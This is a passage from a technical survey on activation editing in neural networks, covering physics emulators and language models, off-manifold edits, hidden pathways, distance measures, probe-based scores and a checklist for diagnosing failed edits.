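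Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, edited this mass inside ShellFlow, a network that generates the energies and directions of the particles in a collision. ShellFlow was trained on hundreds of millions of real collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, without labels showing which muons came from a Z boson. It builds each collision in 200 steps. For each step, the researchers calculated how the final mass of a muon pair depends on the activations for its two muons. They then chose the direction that most selectively changes the mass of pairs near the Z peak, with little effect on other pairs, and added it to the muons' activations.

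The peak moved as they had predicted, from 90.6 GeV to 79.7 with a push of −1 and to 102.9 with a push of +1. Random pushes of equal length and up to twice this strength left it between 89 and 92 GeV. Replacing the activations' component along the chosen direction with its average value broadened the peak by about 18 percent, compared with 1 to 4 percent for random directions. ShellFlow therefore uses this direction when it generates Z bosons without an edit.

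They checked several other quantities:

| Quantity | Expected after the edit | Result for pushes of −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, momentum and mass of each particle | E² = p² + m² | Holds by construction |
| Muon momentum across the beam | Peak near half the Z mass | Moved with the Z mass |
| Muon angles relative to the beam and around it | No fixed expectation | Distributions changed by at most 5.4% and 2% |
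| Other types of particle | Little change | At most 2.4% in well-filled bins |
| Muon pairs below 60 GeV | No change | Less than 4% on average |
| Width of the Z peak | Same percentage change as the mass | Too broad in both directions |

The first relation provides no evidence about the edit, because ShellFlow generates energies and directions, and the formula then determines the momentum. The second is more informative because it suggests that the edit changed the mass mainly through the muons' energies. The small changes in the muons' angles are consistent with this. But Urquía-Calderón and colleagues plotted the angles of single muons, not the angle between the two muons in a pair. Muons fly off evenly around the beam, so the distribution of single-muon angles could stay flat even if the angle within each pair had changed.

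The fitted width clearly differs from what a simple change of mass would produce. If every pair's mass had changed by the same percentage, the width would have grown from 2.4 to 2.7 GeV at +1 and shrunk to 2.1 GeV at −1. Instead, it grew to 3.0 GeV at +1 and 2.7 GeV at −1. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues attribute the extra width to pairs responding to the push by different amounts. They also warn that their fit can't cleanly separate the natural width of the Z from detector blur, so the safe conclusion is that the whole peak became broader.

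The plots can't show whether the edit preserves the balance of momentum. Perpendicular to the beam, the momenta of all the particles in a collision should cancel. ShellFlow receives the momentum carried away by undetected particles as a fixed input, so the total momentum of the visible particles should stay roughly the same. Suppose a muon pair has a combined momentum of 20 GeV perpendicular to the beam, balanced by a spray of other particles. If the edit raises both muons' energies by 13.7 percent and keeps their directions, the pair's momentum becomes 22.7 GeV, and the spray has to change too. The distributions for other particles hardly changed, but they combine many kinds of collision and could hide such a mismatch. Adding up the momenta within each edited collision would show whether the total stayed the same.

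The choice of direction strongly affected how much unrelated pairs changed. With a stronger push of −2, the number of pairs below 60 GeV changed by 11 percent on average. It changed by 36 percent when the researchers instead used the difference between the two groups' average gradients and moved the Z by a similar amount. Even the better method affected another particle when the researchers used it to build a direction for the J/ψ, a lighter particle that also decays into muons. That direction also moved the related ψ(2S) particle, although the method had treated it as one of the pairs to leave alone.

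### Adding a vortex to a fluid

The dependence is stricter in a moving incompressible fluid, where the velocity field and boundary conditions determine the pressure up to a constant. A vortex needs lower pressure at its centre to keep the fluid turning around it. An edit that adds a vortex therefore has to change the velocity and pressure together.

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, tested such an edit in Walrus, a large network trained on simulations of many physical systems. They averaged the activations for flows with vortices and subtracted the average for smooth flows. They then added this difference to the last layer before the network's output stage at every time step. Adding the difference to a smooth flow produced vortices, and subtracting it from a flow with vortices smoothed them out.

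The pressure and both components of velocity changed along with the visible pattern, and Fear and colleagues describe the changes as physically self-consistent. However, they judged this by looking at the plots, and call the physical validity of the edited flows an open problem. They also leave open whether Walrus simulated a flow that had received a realistic disturbance or only made its output look more like a vortex. Because they edited the last layer at every step, it is a serious possibility that only the output changed.

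One of their results counts against full consistency. When they subtracted the vortex direction from a smooth flow, the changes in pressure and vertical velocity both reversed. A vortex that spins the other way has reversed velocities, but its centre still has low pressure, because pressure depends on products of velocities. The reversed pressure pattern would push the fluid outwards. Similarly, reversing the spring's momentum leaves its energy unchanged, so adding and subtracting a single direction cannot change both momentum and energy correctly.

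The reversal disappeared when Fear and colleagues averaged the vortex direction over all positions in the flow. The results were usually more natural, but the vortices were smaller and less well formed. Instead of relying on appearance, they could have tested either version by calculating the pressure from Walrus's predicted velocities and comparing it with the pressure Walrus predicted. The difference would measure how badly an edit breaks the law relating pressure to velocity. The same calculation on unedited predictions would show how much of that error occurs without the edit.

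The results also depended on the starting flow. A small push was enough for flows already close to forming a vortex, and their pressure and velocity looked much more reasonable afterwards. Flows far from forming one needed a much stronger push, and their pressure and vertical velocity were completely distorted by the time a vortex appeared, if one appeared at all.

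## How to interpret an edit that fails or succeeds

An edit strong enough to force a vortex into a smooth flow also ruined the flow's pressure. Such damage can hide the effect of a well-aimed edit or produce the expected output by accident. Experimenters can therefore conclude little from an edit's result until they know how the edit changed the activations and how later layers processed the change.

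### How edits leave the natural activations

Grant and colleagues proved that swapping coordinates between natural activations can produce unnatural ones unless the natural activations fill a box. How often this happens depends on the shape they fill. If they fill a disc evenly, only about 9.5 percent of random swaps land outside it. In a layer that holds the spring's (x, p, E), replacing E with the energy from another run gives an impossible state whenever the two energies differ.

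A set of activations is safe if swapping a value between members always produces another member. A safe set must therefore contain every combination of the values found in its members. Any such combination can be built by starting from a member with the first value and swapping in the others one at a time from members that have them. For a spring, every energy would then have to occur with every position and momentum, which contradicts the definition of energy.

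Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common editing methods move a language model's activations from natural ones. The first adds the difference between two average activations. The second replaces activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as sums of a few learned features. The third swaps subspaces found by distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the points of one cloud must travel to form the other. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural activations was larger than the distance between natural samples. The researchers don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because some departures from natural activations make no difference.

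### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure v is harmless to the next layer if that layer's weights W cancel it:

$$W(h + v) = Wh$$

A departure can also be harmless when later layers respond only to a number's sign. But a departure that doesn't affect one output may still change another. For example, overwriting the spring's energy can change the predicted width of the swing without affecting the next position. Grant and colleagues therefore judge harm by the claim an experiment is meant to support.

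They illustrate a harmful departure with a small network that has four activations and three later units. A unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. The experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
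|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited from the first B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited from the second B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce class A. Editing the first B does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. Editing the second B produces exactly the same unit outputs as a natural A, even though the edited activations never occur naturally.

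As a check, they move the edited activations to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. The first edit then no longer produces class A, and they take this as confirmation that it depended on the departure from natural activations. However, the check also cancels the second edit, which worked through a normal unit, because an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. Both edits end up at (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A activations, which the network doesn't assign to class A.

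A harmful departure may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network adds a context value and chooses among three classes. The edited version of the first B gives class A while the context value is below 0.75 and class C above it, although no natural input gives class C until the context value exceeds 1.25. Similarly, a velocity edit could produce the right motion across open space and fail at the first wall, so experimenters should test an edit in several situations.

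To keep edits closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the training of the alignment search:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^* - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h^*, h_{\text{CL}})$$

h* is the edited activation, and h_CL is the average of natural activations that have the values the edit is meant to produce. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty used alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps still gave the right class more than 99 percent of the time. The swaps also worked better on classes left out of training.

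The penalty shrinks both harmless and harmful departures, so it lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but doesn't rule one out. Averaging causes the same problem for physical quantities as it does for the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fit. Averaging all runs with E = 2 would pull the edit towards the impossible state (0, 0, 2), so the averaged runs must also share the target's position and momentum.

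### The dispute over misleading directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised the concern about hidden pathways before this work. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they built a network that copies a number x to its output through three units. The first unit holds x but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second has an output weight of 2 but is dormant, because it always holds 0. The third holds x and has an output weight of 1, so it carries the number to the output.

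Suppose the run being edited has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as intended. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This second swap takes the difference between the runs in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and transfers part of it to the second unit, which is dormant but can affect the output. An experimenter who looked only at outputs would conclude that this direction carries the value of x.

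They found something similar in the language model GPT-2, which had to complete a sentence with one of two names. In one layer, swapping along a direction found by alignment search closed 46.7 percent of the gap between the two names' scores, while copying the whole layer from the donor widened the gap by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights cancel, the swap's effect fell to 13.5 percent. They concluded that the original swap had activated a normally dormant route.

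Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this removal test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the part of the third unit's direction that the output weights don't cancel is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part gives an output of only 1.8, even though the third unit is the one that actually carries the number. They also regard the GPT-2 direction as a failed search, because it changed the chosen name in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of about half the gap still matters, because several parts of the network contribute to the answer.

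Wu and colleagues are right about the removal test. The whole-layer comparison is harder to dismiss, because copying the whole layer also sets the value along the suspect direction, and the effect disappears once the rest of the layer is consistent with that value. In the copying network, both swaps produce off-manifold activations, since natural activations always have equal first and third units and a zero in the middle. Swapping the third unit gives an activation that differs from the natural (5, 0, 5) only in a unit with no weight. The other swap produces 4 of its 5 units of output through the dormant unit. Interpreting a swap therefore requires knowing which part of its departure from natural activations affects the output, and neither the size of that departure nor a correct output shows this.

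### Measuring distance from natural activations

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a departure as larger in directions where natural activations vary little:

$$D = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

μ is the average natural activation, and Σ records how the activations vary together. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags edited activations with D above 2. It then labels a flagged edit harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. This rule would condemn a correct edit that happened to be slightly off-manifold and worked through the normal route.

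The spring shows a deeper problem. Suppose position and momentum vary independently, each with a normal distribution of average 0 and variance 1. Energy then has an average of 1, a variance of 1 and no correlation with either, so Σ contains no trace of the law that connects them:

| Activations (x, p, E) | Possible spring? | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from nearest possible activation |
|---|---|---|---|
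| (1, 1, 1), the original | Yes | 1.41 | 0 |
| (1, 1.732, 2), position held | Yes | 2.24 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 2), energy overwritten | No | 1.73 | 0.52 |
| (0, 0, 1), the average | No | 0 | 1 |

A cutoff of 2 would reject the correct edit and accept both impossible ones, because the measure treats natural activations as an oval cloud. The spring's activations lie on a curved sheet that leaves the centre of that cloud empty.

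Local measures handle curvature better. One is the distance to the nearest natural activation, and another is the distance to a flat patch fitted to perhaps 30 nearby natural activations. Both need many samples close to the target state. Any cutoff should be based on held-out natural activations, because typical distances grow with the number of dimensions. If natural activations are normally distributed in 192 dimensions, a typical one has a Mahalanobis distance of about 14 from the mean, so a cutoff of 2 would flag almost all of them.

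An edit can have a distance of zero and still produce the wrong state. For example, the activations (0, 2, 2) belong to a possible spring, but not to one still at x = 1. So the experimenter should also compare the edited activations with the native counterfactual for the stated target.

Comparing how far edits move the activations can help rule out general disruption as the cause of an effect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), edits at two neighbouring positions in a text moved the activations about equally far from their original values but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. Disruption alone would not explain that difference, but a hidden pathway that starts at only one of the positions still could.

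### Completeness and selectivity

Probes offer another check on whether the edit produced the intended change. Canby and colleagues calculate completeness and selectivity from the readings of their separate probes, and combine the two into a score for reliability:

$$C = 1 - \delta(P_{\text{edited}}, P_{\text{intended}}) \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m} \qquad R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

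Completeness, C, measures how closely the probe's probabilities for the edited property match the intended ones. Selectivity, S, measures how little the edit changes the probe's probabilities for another property. δ is the difference between two sets of probabilities, and m is its largest possible value. Reliability, R, is high only if C and S are both high. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but if its completeness is zero, its reliability is also zero.

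They scored six methods on the last layer of the language model BERT, each at its most reliable strength. The edited property was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural:

| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe (three methods) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
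| Remove the information (two methods) | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43–0.46 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and the linear push did best in layers 10 to 12, so a method that works well near the output may be a poor choice earlier in the network. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores on two other language models and reports perfect completeness for a newer method, but this means only that a probe gives the intended answer.

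Canby and colleagues suggest that removing a property from a network's internal state scores badly because no natural input lacks that property. Every English noun has a grammatical number, just as every ball has a speed. Erasing the speed information is different from setting the speed to zero, so physical experiments should write in a new value instead of erasing the old one.

Selectivity penalises an edit for changing other quantities, even when their coupling to the edited one requires those changes, so a better score for physical edits compares every probe reading with the target state, such as x = 1, p = 1.732 and E = 2. The experimenter should first check that the probes give these readings on the native counterfactual.

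### Finding out why an edit failed

A failed edit has at least eight possible explanations, of which only one is that the network doesn't use the quantity. The table lists them in the order in which it makes sense to test them:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The target was impossible or the wrong one | Calculate the full target state and its future from the request | No state fits, several fit and have different futures, or the state differs from the one intended |
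| 2. The network can't predict the changed situation | Supply the target state through the input, without an edit | The prediction is wrong there too |
| 3. The test is too coarse | Score the unedited run and a wrong-object edit against the target's future | They score about as well as the native counterfactual |
| 4. The context contradicts the edit | Make the activations for earlier frames agree with the edit, or cut later layers' access to them | The edit works once the conflict is gone |
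| 5. Copies of the old value remain | Look for the old value in other directions, positions and connections, and replace it there too | The edit works only when the copies change as well |
| 6. The edited activations are off-manifold | At the same place, add the difference between the native counterfactual and the original | The native difference works and the edit doesn't |
| 7. Later layers undo the edit | Read the quantity after each later layer, and restore the new value where it fades | The new value fades, and restoring it brings back the effect |
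| 8. The network doesn't use the quantity | Edit a quantity that the network is known to use, with the same method and at the same layer | That edit works, and tests 1 to 7 have found no other explanation |

Tests 1 to 3 come first because they don't require a working edit, and a problem in any of them makes the later tests impossible to interpret. Liao and Cao's energy swaps don't get past test 1 because no target state was specified. Liu and Chen's position edits don't get past test 3 because unedited predictions passed the same basic test as the edited ones.

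Test 2 should cover the whole range of changes that the experimenter plans to make. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, do this for a network that predicts a radar signal from the recorded movements of a walking person. They multiply the speed of every body marker towards or away from the radar by a factor α, leave its sideways motion alone, and rebuild the path. The frequency shift in the radar signal should change by the same factor. They then compare the network's response f(α) with the law's response g(α):

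$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\alpha} \big(f(\alpha) - g(\alpha)\big)^2}{\sum_{\alpha} \big(g(\alpha) - \bar g\big)^2}$$

A score of 1 means that the network follows the law exactly over the tested range. α is limited to values from −1.16 to 1.16 because the radar can't measure speeds above 2.6 metres per second and the fastest speed in the training data was 2.24. An edit to a higher speed could fail because the network never had to represent it. A graded score also helps with test 3, since it can reveal a weak response that a pass-or-fail rule misses.

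Tests 4 to 7 locate the problem inside the network. Before running them separately, the experimenter can copy the complete activation from the native counterfactual into the edited place. If the prediction then changes as it should, that place carries enough information, and the problem is how the experimenter wrote the edit. If it doesn't, the original information reaches the output by another path, such as earlier frames or connections that bypass the layer.

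Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example of such a failure. They wanted two language models to perform a task, in one case translating English to Spanish, even though the examples in the prompt were scrambled. They copied the activation at the last position from a run with correct examples. Copying it at every remaining layer made the models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts, but copying it at only one layer had less than 2 percent as much effect. An edit at one layer can therefore fail even when the copied activation is natural, because the rest of the text still contains conflicting information.

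The old prediction can return after an edit because copies of the old value remain or because later layers undo the change, and the output alone doesn't show which happened. If a probe finds the old value elsewhere at the moment of the edit, later layers may be restoring it from there. If the change fades even after the experimenter has replaced every copy, a later component may be compensating. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components, which are normally inactive and start working only when an edit changes the usual ones. To find them, the experimenter can look for units that are active in the edited run but inactive in both the original run and the native counterfactual.

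The conclusion that a network doesn't use a quantity comes last because it predicts only that an edit will have no effect. The comparison edit in test 8 shows that the method could have found an effect at that layer. For a derived quantity such as energy, the experimenter also needs the two deliberately contradictory edits, one changing only the energy and the other only the momentum. Even then, the negative result applies only to the layer, kind of prediction and range of values tested.

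### Successful edits that use the wrong route

A successful edit needs the first three tests too, since an unedited run may pass them. It also needs a test of the route by which the edit produced its result, which is hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true route in an ordinary network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026; not the Liu and Chen of the disc experiments) solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can activate after an edit. Switching them off shows which successful edits depended on them.

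They then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify those edits. They scored each distance measure by AUROC, the probability that it assigns a larger distance to a randomly chosen wrong-route success than to a randomly chosen right-route one. Guessing would score 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the two local distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that successes that used a planted pathway were usually closer to the natural activations than the others. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task.

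Their alternative test examines the layers after the edit. It limits each unit in those layers to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the edit's effect on the decision disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their natural range, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. First moving the later activations towards natural combinations raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in some cases, but left it near 0.5 in others.

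The failure with unnatural combinations is a problem for edits of coupled quantities. Each number in the activations (1, 1, 2) is ordinary by itself, but the combination is impossible, so limiting units one at a time could miss the kind of contradiction that an energy edit creates. In a physical experiment, though, a simulator can supply native counterfactuals for states very close to the target. The experimenter can then compare the later layers with those runs instead of with all runs that give a similar output.

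Searching for an edit that works makes the problem worse. The same study ran alignment search on models with planted pathways. When those pathways pushed units outside their range, 81 to 100 percent of the successes on the "he" or "she" task from the directions the search found depended mainly on the pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share to below 5 percent.

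The planted pathways show that an edit can succeed through the wrong route, but they don't show how often this happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on one task when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. Ordinary edits may therefore rarely use the wrong route, but this check would miss unnatural combinations of units that are each within their natural range.

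### Changing an answer or changing the state

An edit can work through normal units and still change only the next output. Shih and colleagues tested for this by varying what happens after the edit. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. At one point in the text, they flipped this bit in the activations but left the written text unchanged.

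If the edit changes the state, the model should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same kind. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They also copied the bit from a run whose next answer differed from the correct one. The model followed the current move instead of repeating that run's answer in 80 and 90 percent of these cases in the two versions.

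These results are strong evidence that the models compute from the edited bit. A probe could not have provided this evidence, because the bit appears in the text and a probe could read it perfectly in every model, including comparison models that had not learned to write the intermediate states. In those models, the same edit affected the next state no more than chance would.

Shih and colleagues then examined a popular steering method that adds an average of selected activations. In the first version of the task, it produced the intended next state in 64 percent of cases, but only 6 to 13 percent of the edit's squared length lay in the directions that carried the bit. In the tasks with scrambled examples, one steering vector was 77 times as long as the natural change and achieved 54 percent of the effect of copying every remaining layer. The other was 26 times as long and achieved 82 percent.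 When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, the effect fell below 2 percent. The vectors controlled the answer without reproducing the natural activation, although each of these two comparisons covers only one task and one layer in one model.

Physical models allow a similar test because the correct future depends on later events. After editing a disc's velocity, an experimenter can place the other disc in different positions and check whether the network predicts each collision correctly. If the network takes actions as input, as the model of the car in the valley does, the experimenter can keep the edit and change the driver's next action.

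A longer rollout can also distinguish an edit that changes the state from one that changes only the output. Raising the spring's momentum from 1 to 1.732 at x = 1 should add about 0.07 to its position a tenth of a time unit later, and about 0.73 after a quarter of a cycle. An edit that only adds 0.07 to the output would match the first value but not the second. This test works only if the network carries its state forward separately from its output. If the network takes its own predictions as input, the changed output can imply a higher speed at the next step and lead to the correct motion, even if the edit never changed the momentum inside the network.

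### What off-manifold edits can reveal

Some researchers accept off-manifold edits because these edits show what a network can do. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases of dormant routes as discoveries about the network's causal structure, not as illusions. This position is reasonable when the claim is about control. An engineer who wants a robot to raise its gripper needs to know that an edit works safely and repeatedly, whichever units it uses. Someone looking for a concealed behaviour may need off-manifold edits, because ordinary inputs might never trigger it.

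The same evidence is weak support for a claim about how a network normally predicts motion. Training adjusts a route according to its effect on the training examples, so it doesn't correct the errors of a route that is inactive on all of them. That route's response may be an accident of the initial weights or a side effect of learning something else. In Grant and colleagues' example, unit 3 can produce class A but plays no part in recognising any natural example of A.

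Every edit that changes energy alone is off-manifold. If the output changes after the edit to (1, 1, 2), some later computation can respond to the energy value. That computation might use energy in every run, or it might respond only when energy disagrees with position and momentum. To tell these apart, the experimenter can repeat the edit with smaller and smaller changes in energy. A unit that fires only at a large contradiction will stop firing, while a computation that normally uses energy should keep responding in proportion to the change.
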